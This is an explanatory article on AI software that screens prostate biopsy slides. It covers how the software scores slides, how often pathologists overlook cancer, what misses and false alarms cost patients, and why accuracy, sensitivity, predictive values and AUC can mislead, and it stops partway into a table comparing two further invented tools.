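# Evaluating AI screening of prostate biopsy slides: sensitivity, accuracy and missed cancers

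## How prostate biopsies are read and what the software does

AI screening of prostate biopsy slides uses image-analysis software to sort scanned microscope slides by whether they look suspicious for cancer. The tissue comes from needle biopsies, usually done because an MRI scan or a blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA) raised concern. "Screening" here means a step in the pathology laboratory, not PSA testing of healthy men. Several companies sell such software. *Artificial intelligence in genitourinary pathology* (Patel, Parwani and Satturwar, 2025) lists six products, including Paige Prostate, whose detection module the US Food and Drug Administration approved in 2021.

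Sensitivity is the share of cancers that the software flags, and accuracy is the share of all slides that it classifies correctly. Whether sensitivity matters more, as people often claim, depends a good deal on how the software classifies a slide and who looks at the slide afterwards.

### From needle to report

*An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (Browning, Colling and colleagues, 2026) describes Articulate Pro, a study that brought Paige Prostate into routine work at three National Health Service centres in England. One patient's diagnosis depended on a single tiny spot of tissue.

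In a biopsy like his, a urologist passes a needle into the prostate, through either the rectum or the skin in front of it, and withdraws thin cylinders of tissue called cores. The European Association of Urology's guideline, EAU (2026), sets a minimum of 12 cores for systematic sampling of the whole gland. Where MRI shows a clear lesion, the guideline now favours sampling the lesion and its surroundings. In one meta-analysis, that approach took a median of 9.5 cores, compared with 16.5 for targeted and systematic sampling together. MRI also spares some men a biopsy, but *Dataset for histopathology reports for prostatic carcinoma* (Oxley, Colling and colleagues, 2024), the Royal College of Pathologists' reporting guide, notes that workload has not fallen at any pathology centre as a result.

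Technicians fix the cores in formalin, lay them flat in paraffin wax and shave off sections a few thousandths of a millimetre thick. Prostate cores are thinner than breast cores and tend to curl or break. Oxley and colleagues advise putting no more than three in a block and keeping spare sections. They also advise cutting each block at three or more depths, because a small focus of cancer may appear at one depth but not the next. The technicians then stain the sections with haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), which turns cell nuclei blue-purple and most other tissue pink, and a scanner photographs each slide at 20 to 40 times magnification. According to *Unleashing the potential of digital pathology data*, each pixel of the resulting whole-slide image covers 0.25 to 0.5 micrometres.

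The pathologist searches these images, or the glass slides, for malignant glands. A benign gland has an outer layer of basal cells, which a cancerous gland lacks. This layer can be hard to see on H&E. *Artificial intelligence in prostate biopsy* (Alwahaibi, 2026) also lists several harmless conditions that resemble cancer, including atrophy and basal cell hyperplasia. For doubtful glands, the pathologist orders immunohistochemistry (IHC), which is antibody staining of the spare sections. Two of the usual markers, p63 and high-molecular-weight cytokeratin, stain basal cells, and a third, AMACR, tends to stain cancer. Before the software was introduced, pathologists at the three Articulate Pro hospitals requested IHC in 26% to 40% of cases.

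The patient had a doubtful focus of this kind. His pathologist saw it, leaned towards benign and drafted a report to that effect. After a second look and a combined p63 and AMACR stain, the diagnosis in the final report was cancer.

Pathologists then grade any cancer by assigning Gleason patterns from 3 to 5, according to how far the glands have lost their normal structure. They add two patterns to make a Gleason score and convert the score into a Grade Group. A score of 6 (3+3) is Grade Group 1. A score of 7 is Group 2 if pattern 3 predominates (3+4) and Group 3 if pattern 4 does (4+3). A score of 8 is Group 4, and 9 or 10 is Group 5. The EAU guideline calls for a grade at each biopsy site, along with the number of positive cores and the extent of cancer in them.

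A multidisciplinary team considers the report alongside the PSA level and tumour stage. The man with the tiny focus had Grade Group 1 disease and went onto active surveillance, regular monitoring that delays or avoids surgery and radiotherapy. His team would not have offered him surveillance after a benign report. For another man in the study, a change from Grade Group 2 to 3 ruled out surveillance, and surgeons removed his prostate. Uptake of surveillance also varies by country. *European Society of Urogenital Radiology (ESUR) perspectives* reports uptake of 88% among low-risk men in Sweden and 27% among eligible men in Germany.

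Some foci stay unresolved even after IHC. The pathologist reports these as atypical small acinar proliferation (ASAP), which is a statement of suspicion, not a disease. The EAU guideline puts ASAP at under 5% of biopsies, but the label has no sharp criteria, and its share in Articulate Pro ranged from 2.9% to 9.2% across sites and phases. *Prostate cancer detection after atypical small acinar proliferation (ASAP)* (Anbarasan, Raslan and colleagues, 2024) followed 472 men in Oxford, of whom 237 had another biopsy. Within two years, 24.1% of those 237 had cancer of Grade Group 2 or higher, and another 32.5% had Grade Group 1. Doctors had chosen men who seemed at higher risk for re-biopsy, so these figures probably overstate the risk for everyone with ASAP. A pooled analysis in the EAU guideline, from before MRI became routine, found cancer in 31% of repeat biopsies and clinically significant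 cancer in 12%.

### Why the search is hard

The 1,613 cases in Articulate Pro had at least 14,000 H&E slides, or nearly nine per man. In *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, Saraf, Teng and colleagues (2026) say that reporting a case of 12 to 18 cores takes from 20 minutes to more than an hour.

Most of that time goes on benign tissue. *Terabyte-scale Deep Multiple Instance Learning for Classification and Localization in Pathology* (Campanella, Silva and Fuchs, 2018) describes a dataset of 12,160 prostate biopsy slides from Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, 80% of which had no cancer. In Articulate Pro's baseline phase, 61% to 76% of the men did have cancer. The hospitals differ, but the figures are compatible because the first counts slides and the second counts men, and a man with cancer in one core may have eleven clean ones.

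The cancer can be very small. In a section of one core 15 mm long and 1 mm wide, a round focus of cancer 0.3 mm across fills about half of one per cent of the tissue. On a scan at 0.25 micrometres per pixel, the section is 60,000 by 4,000 pixels and the focus is 1,200 pixels wide. These proportions are realistic, as Campanella and colleagues show a slide on which the diagnosis depends on about six small glands.

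### From tiles to a slide score

Sharma, Liu and Rantalainen (2025) explain in *A method for spatial interpretation of weakly supervised deep learning models* that a whole-slide image is too large for ordinary hardware to process at once. Developers therefore usually cut it into small squares, called tiles. Campanella and colleagues discarded the blank background, which left about 100 tissue tiles per slide at 5 times magnification, or 1,000 at 20 times. A neural network, a program whose internal settings are learned from examples, then gives each tile a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for tiles that look more like cancer.

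Next, the software must combine a thousand tile scores into one score for the slide. Suppose the one tile with cancer scores 0.90 and the other 999 score 0.02. The average is 0.021, barely above the score of the cancer-free tiles, while the maximum is 0.90. Campanella and colleagues used the maximum, which matches how a pathologist reasons, because one malignant gland makes the slide malignant.

Most newer systems do something in between. *ReaMIL* (2026) describes attention pooling as the standard method, in which the network learns how much weight to give each tile. The weights apply to numerical descriptions of the tiles rather than to their scores, but the effect is similar. If the cancer tile in the example received 70% of the weight, the slide would score about 0.64. Many current systems get these descriptions from a large network that other researchers have already trained on millions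 of tissue tiles.

In the last step, the software compares the slide's score with a threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, it flags a slide scoring 0.64 but not one scoring 0.45. Many products also display a heat map, a coloured overlay that marks the suspicious area.

### Training on slide labels alone

One way to train the network is to have experts outline the cancer. For the system that Saraf and colleagues tested, 27 pathologists made 469,577 annotations on 2,115 slides. They labelled ASAP as Gleason pattern 3, accepting more false alarms to miss fewer cancers.

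Multiple-instance learning avoids the outlining. Its only labels are the slide diagnoses already sitting in the hospital's records. In the version that Campanella and colleagues used, the software scores every tile, picks the highest-scoring tile on each slide, and adjusts the network as though the slide's diagnosis belonged to that tile. Then it starts again. Here are two invented slides with four tiles each:

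| Slide | Diagnosis on record | Tile scores, first pass | Adjustment | Tile scores, next pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Cancer | 0.10, **0.60**, 0.20, 0.05 | Push the 0.60 tile towards 1 | 0.10, **0.80**, 0.15, 0.05 |
| B | Benign | 0.15, 0.05, **0.70**, 0.30 | Push the 0.70 tile towards 0 | 0.10, 0.05, 0.25, **0.30** |

The software isn't given the location of the cancer on slide A, so its first guess may be wrong. The 0.60 tile might show a shrunken but harmless gland, in which case the adjustment makes the network more likely to score such glands as cancer. But shrunken glands also appear on benign slides, where they will get the highest scores and training will lower those scores. Over many slides, only patterns that occur on cancer slides and not on benign ones should keep high scores. This takes many slides. Campanella and colleagues trained on sets of 100 to 6,000 and found that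 performance depended heavily on the number.

With this shortcut, a large, obvious tumour will usually supply the top tile, so the model may never train on a small or odd-looking focus elsewhere on the same slide. That could be one reason models trained mainly on common subtypes misclassify rare ones, a weakness Patel and colleagues report.

Taking the maximum also makes small cancers easy to miss. Suppose only one of a slide's 1,000 tiles contains cancer, and it scores 0.45 while the others score below 0.30. At a threshold of 0.5, the software classifies 999 tiles correctly but misses the cancer. If the network recognises nine cancer tiles in ten and its errors are independent, it will miss 10% of slides with one cancer tile but only 0.1% of those with three. Errors are rarely independent, because neighbouring tiles look alike, so the real gain from extra cancer tiles is smaller. Taking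 the maximum can also cause false alarms. With 1,000 tiles and a 1-in-10,000 chance of a false alarm on each, nearly 10% of benign slides would be flagged.

The misses that Campanella and colleagues examined fit this account. Their software, an early system, missed 33 cancer slides in a test set of 1,824. On review, an expert found no cancer on six of them and very little on the rest. In Articulate Pro, Paige Prostate failed to flag 17 cases diagnosed as cancer or ASAP in the final report, 15 of them ASAP. But the pathologists who wrote the final reports could see the software's output, so the count would not include a cancer that both missed.

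Once a threshold is set, each call the software makes has one of four outcomes. Flagging a slide that contains cancer is a true positive, and flagging a benign slide is a false positive. Leaving a benign slide unflagged is a true negative, and leaving a slide with cancer unflagged is a false negative. The same outcomes apply to a case, meaning all of one man's slides together. The counts can differ because a case is still a true positive if the software misses the cancer on one slide but flags it on another.

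### Who sees the slide

The consequence of a false negative depends on how the laboratory uses the tool. In a second read, the pathologist examines every slide before consulting the software, so any cancer the software misses is on a slide the pathologist has already examined. In one phase of Articulate Pro, pathologists had to order any extra stains they wanted and lock their report before opening the software's output.

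The two readings are less separate than the procedure suggests. The man with the tiny focus was in this phase. His pathologist had been considering IHC, but knew the software would analyze the slide next and expected it to flag the spot, which it did. Browning and colleagues concede that without the software the pathologist would have requested the stain anyway. It would therefore be too simple to count his cancer as one the pathologist missed and the software caught.

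In a concurrent read, the pathologist can consult the output at any point during the case. A pathologist still reads every slide, but may already know which ones have no flag. Eight of the study's 11 pathologists answered a survey at the end, and they ranked supporting a benign diagnosis when nothing was flagged as the software's most useful function. A false negative does harm in the same situation, by supporting a benign diagnosis when cancer is present. Browning and colleagues recommend that pathologists still examine all the tissue on the slide.

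In prescreening, the software analyses slides before a pathologist sees them. In the mildest form, it only reorders the queue so that suspicious cases reach the pathologist sooner, and someone still reads every slide. In stronger forms, slides below the threshold get a quick glance or no human reading. This could save labour. Patel and colleagues cite a Swedish simulation that projected an 80% cut in the cores needing manual review. That saving depends on leaving most cores to the software alone. No pathologist would look at those cores, even if one held a cancer whose highest-scoring tile scored 0.45.

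## What a missed cancer costs and what a false alarm costs

A man whose cancer is on an unread slide might lose his chance of a cure, or he might come to no harm. The outcome depends on the tumour's grade, whether another of his cores also contains cancer, and how soon his doctors test him again. The argument for putting sensitivity first depends on a missed cancer being far worse than a false alarm, which is true of only some missed cancers.

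### Needle, pathologist, software

A biopsy can miss a cancer because the needle never reached it. The cores sample less than 0.1% of the prostate's volume, according to Chelebian, Avenel and colleagues (2025), in *A clinical prostate biopsy dataset with undetected cancer*. MRI helps doctors aim the needle, but they still miss some tumours. *Meeting Cancer Detection Benchmarks in MRI/Ultrasound Fusion Biopsy for Prostate Cancer* (2025) reports on 83 men who had a highly suspicious lesion on MRI but no cancer in their biopsy. Over a median follow-up of 30 months, 11 of them turned out to have cancer.

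Even when a tumour is on the slide, the pathologist can overlook it or the software can fail to flag it. Only these two errors concern slide reading. Suppose a pathologist overlooks 2% of cancer slides and the software fails to flag 5%. If the software is used for a second read, a cancer goes undetected only when both fail. That would happen on 0.1% of cancer slides if the errors were independent, but the real figure would be higher because small foci are hard for both. If the software alone clears the slides, 5% of cancer slides are missed. The value of the software's sensitivity therefore depends partly on how often pathologists overlook cancer.

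### How often pathologists overlook cancer

Researchers usually measure missed cancers by having specialists reread old slides. In *False-negative Prostate Needle Biopsies*, Wolters and colleagues (2010) studied 196 men in a screening trial who had a biopsy reported as benign and were diagnosed with cancer in a later screening round. Two urological pathologists reread the earlier biopsies and found overlooked cancer in 16 men (8.2%) and ASAP in 19 (9.7%). Every overlooked cancer was Grade Group 1.

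The 8.2% applies only to men later diagnosed with cancer, who were the most likely to have had an abnormality on their earlier slides. After correcting for this, Wolters and colleagues estimated an overall false-negative rate of 1.1% for cancer and 1.3% for ASAP. The overlooked lesions tended to have fewer than ten abnormal glands, or glands mixed in with benign ones. At least 161 of the 196 men had neither cancer nor ASAP on their earlier slides, so in most of the men, either the needle had missed the tumour or the tumour had not yet formed.

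A smaller re-review had a similar result. *Histopathologic Review of Previously Negative Prostatic Core Needle Biopsies* (2008) covers 87 men with newly diagnosed cancer whose earlier biopsies had not led to a diagnosis. Two of the earlier biopsies contained cancer, each a microscopic focus of Grade Group 1.

*Understanding the errors made by artificial intelligence algorithms in histopathology* (Evans and Snead, 2024) cites two larger studies. In Oxley's earlier study, a review of 4,192 cores changed 22 diagnoses (about 0.5%) from benign to cancer. In the study by Kronz and colleagues, reviewers found 87 missed lesions among 3,251 patients. Finding the lesion the first time would definitely have changed care for 15 patients, possibly for another 17, and not for the other 55.

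The most recent of these re-reviews covered men who already had a cancer diagnosis. Okubo, Yamamoto and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnostic significance of reassessment of prostate biopsy specimens by experienced urological pathologists*, re-read the biopsies of 1,325 men referred to a Japanese cancer centre. The first pathologist had missed a cancerous lesion in 79 of them (6%), and 63 of the 79 lesions were under a millimetre long. Only one of these misses changed the man's highest Grade Group. Grading errors were much more common. Re-reading changed the highest Grade Group in 452 men (34%), usually upwards.

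These rates can't be averaged, because one is a share of cores, another of all patients and another of only men with known cancer. They also depend on whoever rereads the slides, who can overlook the same focus. But the studies all found that pathologists seldom overlook cancer, and that what they overlook is usually tiny. Where the studies give a grade for cancers in biopsies first reported as benign, it is the lowest grade.

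### The Swedish study of "missed" cancers

In August 2025 a Swedish study seemed to contradict this. According to Uppsala University's press release, *AI can find cancer pathologists miss* (2025), software had found signs of cancer that pathologists had not observed in more than 80% of samples from men who later developed the disease. Clarke (2025) covered the study for the trade press in *AI tool can detect prostate cancer missed by pathologists*.

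*Discovery of tumour indicating morphological changes in benign prostate biopsies through AI* (Chelebian, Avenel and colleagues, 2025) used 587 slides from 213 men in Umeå, all with raised PSA and a first biopsy reported as benign. Within 30 months, 88 of the men were diagnosed with cancer, while the other 125 stayed free of cancer for at least eight years. The researchers trained a network by multiple-instance learning, labelling each slide by the man's later outcome rather than the diagnosis on record. A slide counted as positive if the man later had cancer of Grade Group 2 or higher.

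They hypothesised that a cancer alters the benign tissue around it, so a core from nearby might carry traces of a tumour the needle had missed. They were looking for these traces, not for overlooked tumour. The tiles that most influenced the network's decisions often showed stroma, the supporting tissue between the glands, with more collagen and less smooth muscle than usual.

In the dataset paper, Chelebian and colleagues list misclassified cancer as one possible reason for a benign first report, but call it unlikely in their data. Neither paper describes a second look by a pathologist to rule it out. If the 8.2% from Wolters and colleagues applied here, about 7 of the 88 men would have had overlooked cancer on their first slides. A few tumours may therefore have been overlooked, but too few to explain the main result, and in most of these men the biopsy needle missed the cancer.

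The performance figures come from a test set of only 43 men, 12 of whom later had cancer of Grade Group 2 or higher. The software flagged 11 of the 12, a sensitivity of 92%, but with so few men the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to nearly 100%. It also flagged 10 of the other 31. Uppsala University states that half the men developed aggressive cancer, but the paper's table shows that 57 of 213, or 27%, had cancer of Grade Group 2 or higher. Clarke describes all 88 cancers as clinically significant, although 31 were Grade Group 1.

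The researchers suggest using such software to decide how soon a man needs another check, which is reasonable if larger studies confirm the result. Many of the men it flagged would still be healthy. If one in ten men with a benign biopsy later developed a significant cancer, about a quarter of the flagged men would develop one. Predicting cancer from benign tissue also differs from finding cancer on a slide, and the researchers did not estimate how often pathologists overlook tumour.

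### What happens to the man

After a false benign report, a man's PSA usually remains a reason for concern. His doctors may repeat the blood test, order an MRI or take another biopsy, and the miss then results in a delay and a second procedure. If nobody follows him up, the tumour may spread before anyone finds it.

Wolters and colleagues found that the cancers eventually diagnosed in men with an overlooked lesion were much the same at diagnosis as those in men whose first biopsy was truly benign. This is reassuring, but the comparison includes at most 35 men with overlooked cancer or ASAP, all in a trial that invited them back for another round of screening.

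Nobody could run a trial that hides cancer from patients. The nearest substitute is ProtecT, a British trial that compared monitoring with immediate treatment. Hamdy, Donovan and colleagues (2023) report its results after a median of 15 years. The trial assigned 1,643 men with localised cancer at random to active monitoring, surgery or radiotherapy. Prostate cancer killed 45 of them: 17 in the monitoring group, 12 in the surgery group and 16 in the radiotherapy group, differences that chance could easily explain. Here are the deaths by grade at diagnosis:

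| Grade Group at diagnosis | Active monitoring | Surgery | Radiotherapy | All men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 of 419 (2.6%) | 5 of 425 (1.2%) | 9 of 424 (2.1%) | 25 of 1,268 (2.0%) |
| 2 | 4 of 93 (4.3%) | 5 of 102 (4.9%) | 4 of 80 (5.0%) | 13 of 275 (4.7%) |
| 3 to 5 | 2 of 33 (6.1%) | 2 of 25 (8.0%) | 3 of 41 (7.3%) | 7 of 99 (7.1%) |

Holding off treatment made the cancer more likely to spread. It spread in 9.4% of the monitored men, compared with 4.7% after surgery and 5.0% after radiotherapy. That is roughly one extra man with metastases for every 21 assigned to monitoring instead of surgery.

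A delay in diagnosis of a year or two probably makes little difference to the survival of a man with Grade Group 1 disease. But he is worse off than the men monitored in ProtecT, who knew they had cancer. They had PSA tests every three months in the first year and every six to twelve months after that, and a fast rise in PSA prompted a review. About 30% had surgery or radiotherapy within three years, and 61% had by the end of follow-up. A man with a false benign report gets no such monitoring unless his doctors remain suspicious.

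The trial also doesn't settle how much harm a missed high-grade cancer does. Only 99 of its men had Grade Group 3 or higher, and seven deaths are too few to show whether treatment helped them. *From Radical Treatment to Structured Active Surveillance* adds that similar mortality doesn't prove the options equivalent on every outcome. Hamdy and colleagues discuss a Scandinavian trial that gives better evidence that delay can be dangerous. Its patients had symptoms, and about half had disease outside the prostate. They did better with radical treatment than with watchful waiting. A missed high-grade tumour could reach that stage before anyone treats it.

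### Whether Grade Group 1 is cancer

If most overlooked tumours are Grade Group 1, how much those misses matter depends largely on whether Grade Group 1 should count as cancer. *When is prostate cancer really cancer?* summarises the case against counting it. It is so common in autopsies of older men that it may be a normal part of ageing, and pure Grade Group 1 disease cannot metastasise. Kovac, Weiss and Arap (2025), in *Rethinking Gleason 6 Prostate Cancer*, propose calling it a "prostatic neoplasm of low malignant potential".

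The World Health Organization kept the cancer label for grade group 1 tumours in its 2022 classification, and Netto, Amin and colleagues defend that decision in *Prostate adenocarcinoma grade group 1*. Kovac and colleagues expect pathologists to object to dropping the label because these tumours look like cancer under the microscope and can progress. They also raise the legal risk that a patient might later claim his doctor failed to disclose a serious diagnosis.

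UCLA Health's *Should lowest-risk prostate ‘cancer’ still be called cancer?* describes how researchers modeled the effect of dropping the word "cancer" from the lowest-risk diagnosis in the US population. In their model, the change causes 452 extra deaths a year because some men abandon surveillance, but prevents 2,835 because more men agree to PSA screening once they have less reason to fear needless treatment. The net gain of nearly 2,400 lives a year depends on guesses about how men and their doctors would react to a new name.

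A Grade Group 1 biopsy can miss higher-grade cancer because it shows only the grade of the tissue the needle collected. In the ProtecT trial, when surgeons removed the prostate within a year, about a third of the tumours proved to be of higher grade than the biopsy had indicated. This explains most of the apparent conflict between the claim that pure Grade Group 1 cancer is harmless and the trial's finding that 53 of the 104 men who developed metastases had a Grade Group 1 biopsy. These biopsies predated MRI targeting, which makes it less likely that a biopsy will underestimate the grade but doesn't rule it out.

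Both sides of the naming dispute want these men under surveillance, and for slide reading that matters more than the name. A small Grade Group 1 focus may do no harm itself, but finding it leads to follow-up that could reveal more serious disease. If it is missed, the man goes without that follow-up, unless his PSA or MRI would have led to it anyway.

### What a false alarm costs

A false flag does the least harm when the pathologist looks at the marked spot, recognises a harmless gland and moves on. If the gland is doubtful, the pathologist may order immunohistochemistry (IHC) or deeper sections, or ask a colleague's opinion, and the man waits longer for his result. If the doubt remains, the pathologist reports atypical small acinar proliferation (ASAP), and the man may face another biopsy. At worst, the pathologist accepts the flag and diagnoses a cancer that isn't there.

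That last error seems to be rare without software. Okubo and colleagues changed four of 1,334 referred cancer diagnoses to atypical glands. Software could make the error more common, though. *Harnessing artificial intelligence for prostate cancer management* cites a small study in which pathologists were willing to trust the software whether or not it was accurate. The review also cites a study in which pathologists considered some false alarms useful because the marked areas deserved a closer look and extra staining.

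The number of false alarms varies widely between products. *Modern integrative prostate cancer diagnostics* (Grobholz, Burn and Prause, 2025) cites a meta-analysis in which specificity ranged from 68% to 99%. In a laboratory with 1,000 slides, 200 of them with cancer, software with 95% sensitivity would correctly flag 190. It would also flag 8 slides without cancer at 99% specificity, and 256 at 68%. At 68%, more than half the flags would be wrong, and a pathologist who spends all day dismissing them may start to dismiss correct ones too. Because of this alert fatigue, a tool with high sensitivity in testing can miss more cancers in use.

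Correct flags can also cause harm through overdiagnosis, which means finding a real cancer that would never have troubled the man. Overdiagnosis isn't counted among false positives, and higher sensitivity can increase it. *Overdiagnosis and Overtreatment in Prostate Cancer* lists the harms of treating such tumours, including incontinence, erectile dysfunction and bowel problems. Surveillance avoids most of these harms and guidelines recommend it, but according to UCLA Health, up to 40% of American men with Grade Group 1 disease still have treatment.

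Suppose more sensitive software finds Grade Group 1 cancer in 100 American men who would otherwise have had a benign report. Up to 40 of them would have surgery or radiotherapy. In ProtecT, deaths among Grade Group 1 men were 1.4 percentage points lower with surgery than with monitoring, a difference that could be due to chance. If it is real, operating on all 100 men would prevent one or two deaths in 15 years, and operating on only 40 would prevent fewer than one. Surveillance would also help some of the 100 by catching a hidden higher-grade tumour, but that benefit is harder to estimate. For the man with the tiny focus in the Articulate Pro study, the diagnosis may have led to surveillance that will one day save his life, or it may have made him a cancer patient without any gain to his health.

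### Judging a miss by its effect on the patient

Sensitivity counts every missed cancer once, whatever its grade. Evans and Snead object that developers usually train networks as though all mistakes were equally bad, then publish totals that don't distinguish between them. They propose that researchers also record how each error would have affected the patient: no change in care, a delayed diagnosis, or missed or delayed tests or treatment.

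In an earlier study of Paige Prostate, the software missed cancer in five cores, each from a different man. In four of the men, it detected cancer in another core. The fifth was already under surveillance for a small tumour. All five misses lower the software's sensitivity per core, but probably none would have changed a man's treatment. Missing atypical small acinar proliferation (ASAP) can matter more than it seems to, because a suspicious focus prompts extra sections and stains, which sometimes reveal cancer.

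This kind of review requires somebody to look up each patient's other cores and likely treatment, and specialists may disagree about what counts as serious. One literature review that Evans and Snead cite found 81 definitions of a major discrepancy in pathology. Evans, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the pathological and clinical implications of errors*, nevertheless carried out an error review of this kind for colon biopsy software designed to report normal cases automatically. They concentrated on the software's false negatives as the errors most likely to cause harm.

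By this standard, the case for putting sensitivity first is strongest for a tumour of Grade Group 3 or higher in a man with no other positive core, because he needs treatment and nothing else in the biopsy would show it. The same applies to many Grade Group 2 tumours, though some men with these tumours would go onto surveillance. The case is much weaker for one more small focus in a man already diagnosed with cancer of the same grade. An isolated Grade Group 1 focus lies in between, and its importance depends on how closely doctors would have followed the man without that finding.

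A pathologist who reviews a flagged slide can correct a false alarm, but cannot correct a missed cancer on a slide that only the software has read. The software can also mislead pathologists who do read the slide. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* describes an experiment on tissue other than prostate, in which pathologists using software missed 35 diagnoses. The software was also wrong in 19 of these, which came from only six cases. Pathologists had diagnosed four of those six cases correctly without the software.

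Pathologists mostly miss tiny, low-grade cancers, but software may miss different ones. The six cases in that experiment involved artefacts, awkwardly angled cuts and unusual-looking tumours, and a prostate tool could miss a large, high-grade cancer for similar reasons. The pathologists' record is therefore weak evidence that a laboratory can safely let software clear slides by itself.

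## Choosing the metric: why accuracy misleads and what sensitivity leaves out

Suppose a laboratory tests two tools on the same 2,000 cores, of which 300 contain cancer. Tool A misses 60 of the cancers and raises 17 false alarms. Tool B misses 3 and raises 102. Most pathologists would probably want Tool B, at least if someone reviews the cores it flags. But Tool A has the higher accuracy, 96.2% against 94.8%.

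### Five percentages from four counts

The usual percentages are all calculated from four counts: true positives (TP), false positives (FP), true negatives (TN) and false negatives (FN). The last column of this table is for a trivial program that calls every core benign.

| | Formula | Tool A | Tool B | All benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged (TP) | | 240 | 297 | 0 |
| Cancers missed (FN) | | 60 | 3 | 300 |
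| False alarms (FP) | | 17 | 102 | 0 |
| Benign cores left unflagged (TN) | | 1,683 | 1,598 | 1,700 |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) ÷ all cores | 96.2% | 94.8% | 85% |
| Sensitivity | TP ÷ (TP + FN) | 80% | 99% | 0% |
| Specificity | TN ÷ (TN + FP) | 99% | 94% | 100% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | TP ÷ (TP + FP) | 93.4% | 74.4% | none (no flags) |
| Negative predictive value (NPV) | TN ÷ (TN + FN) | 96.6% | 99.8% | 85% |

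Sensitivity and specificity start from the true diagnosis. Sensitivity, for example, is the proportion of the 300 cores with cancer that the tool flagged. PPV and NPV start from the tool's output, so Tool A's PPV is the proportion of its 257 flagged cores that had cancer. A pathologist looking at a flagged core doesn't yet have the diagnosis, so PPV is closer to what she needs. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) call PPV and NPV more clinically relevant for this reason in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, a guide to 32 such measures.

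### Why Tool A wins on accuracy

A laboratory that switched from Tool A to Tool B would find 57 more cancers and get 85 more false alarms. Accuracy counts both kinds of error equally, so the switch appears to lose 28 correct answers in 2,000. Tool A is the better choice only if a missed cancer is considered less than one and a half times as bad as a false alarm. Some missed cancers are nearly harmless, but if a false alarm takes a pathologist half a minute, a ratio that low is hard to justify.

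The program that calls every core benign is the extreme case. It finds no cancer but is 85% accurate, because 85% of the cores are benign. If only 5% of the cores had cancer, it would be 95% accurate.

Accuracy is a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity, and the weights depend on prevalence, the share of cores that contain cancer. Writing *p* for prevalence:

accuracy = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × specificity

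Here *p* is 0.15, so specificity gets 85% of the weight. Tool A's 5-point lead in specificity adds 4.25 points to its accuracy, while Tool B's 19-point lead in sensitivity adds only 2.85.

The two tools are equally accurate when about 21% of the cores contain cancer, and above that Tool B is more accurate. Saraf and colleagues tested their software on 150 slides, 73% of which were malignant. On a set with that mix, Tool B would be 97.6% accurate and Tool A 85.2%, though both would be exactly as good at recognising cancer as before. A ranking by accuracy therefore depends partly on the mix of slides chosen for the test.

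### How prevalence changes PPV and NPV

Prevalence also enters both predictive values:

PPV = *p* × sensitivity ÷ [*p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)]

NPV = (1 − *p*) × specificity ÷ [(1 − *p*) × specificity + *p* × (1 − sensitivity)]

The next table keeps each tool's sensitivity and specificity fixed and changes only the share of cores with cancer.

| Cores with cancer | Accuracy, A | Accuracy, B | PPV, A | PPV, B | NPV, A | NPV, B |
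|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 98.1% | 94.3% | 80.8% | 46.5% | **98.9%** | 99.9% |
| 15% | 96.2% | 94.8% | 93.4% | 74.4% | 96.6% | 99.8% |
| 50% | 89.5% | 96.5% | 98.8% | 94.3% | 83.2% | **98.9%** |

The two figures in bold are both 98.9%, although Tool A misses one cancer in five and Tool B misses one in a hundred. Tool A's figure is high because there were very few cancers for it to miss.

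This matters most for prescreening. NPV is useful there because it gives the share of unread cores that are truly benign, but it should be compared with a baseline. Software that flagged cores at random would have an NPV equal to the share of benign cores, which is 95% if one core in 20 has cancer. An advertised NPV of 97% would then be a small improvement on chance. Counting the missed cancers also helps. In the original 2,000 cores, Tool A misses one cancer for every 29 cores it leaves unflagged, and Tool B misses one for every 534.

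PPV falls as cancer gets rarer. At 5% prevalence, more than half of Tool B's flags are false positives, so a laboratory that sees few cancers could find the tool tiresome even though its sensitivity and specificity are the same there.

The formulas for sensitivity and specificity don't include the prevalence *p*, which is a good reason to prefer them when comparing results from different hospitals. But they aren't fixed properties of the software. The same software will have a lower sensitivity at a hospital where most cancers are tiny than at one where they fill half the core.

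### What a high sensitivity can hide

A program that flags every core has a sensitivity of 100%, but it also raises 1,700 false alarms and leaves the pathologist to read everything. The problem is harder to spot in less extreme cases. Software that flagged nine cores in ten at random would catch about 90% of the cancers, so a sensitivity of 90% is not by itself evidence of skill. Sensitivity doesn't account for false alarms. Specificity does, and for this software it would be about 10%. The two figures add up to about 100% for any tool that guesses.

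So sensitivity should be reported with specificity, and both should be measured at the same threshold. Suppose Tools A and B are the same product, with a high threshold for A and a low one for B. The vendor could truthfully advertise "sensitivity up to 99%" and "specificity up to 99%". A buyer would expect 3 missed cancers and 17 false alarms in 2,000 cores, but no setting of the product achieves both.

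Ranges in review articles can lead to the same mistake. *Beyond PSA*, a 2025 review, cites a meta-analysis with sensitivities of 87% to 100% and specificities of 68% to 99%. The 100% sensitivity and the 99% specificity may come from different studies, and the study with 100% sensitivity may even be the one with 68% specificity.

### The area under the curve

Software gives every core a score before anyone chooses a threshold, and the AUC measures how well those scores separate cancer from benign tissue. It is the probability that a randomly chosen core with cancer scores higher than a randomly chosen benign core, with a tie counting as half. In the example, there are 300 × 1,700 = 510,000 such pairs. If the software ranks 499,800 of them correctly, its AUC is 0.98. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

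The name comes from a graph that plots sensitivity against the share of benign cores flagged, which is 1 minus the specificity. The first point uses a threshold so high that the software flags nothing, and each later point uses a slightly lower one. The points trace the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the area under it equals the share of correctly ordered pairs.

Researchers like the AUC because they don't have to defend a threshold, and adding more benign cores of the same kind doesn't change the result. The AUC measures ranking equally well whether cancer is rare or common, so Van Calster and colleagues seem right to see no grounds for some researchers' argument that it misleads when the disease is rare. But they also hold that no AUC is high enough to show that a model is useful. For example, dividing every score by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but software with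 a threshold of 0.5 would then never flag anything.

For screening there is a more practical problem, which is that most of the curve covers thresholds no laboratory would use. Here are two more invented tools, tested on the same 2,000 cores:

| | Tool C | Tool D |
|---|---|---|
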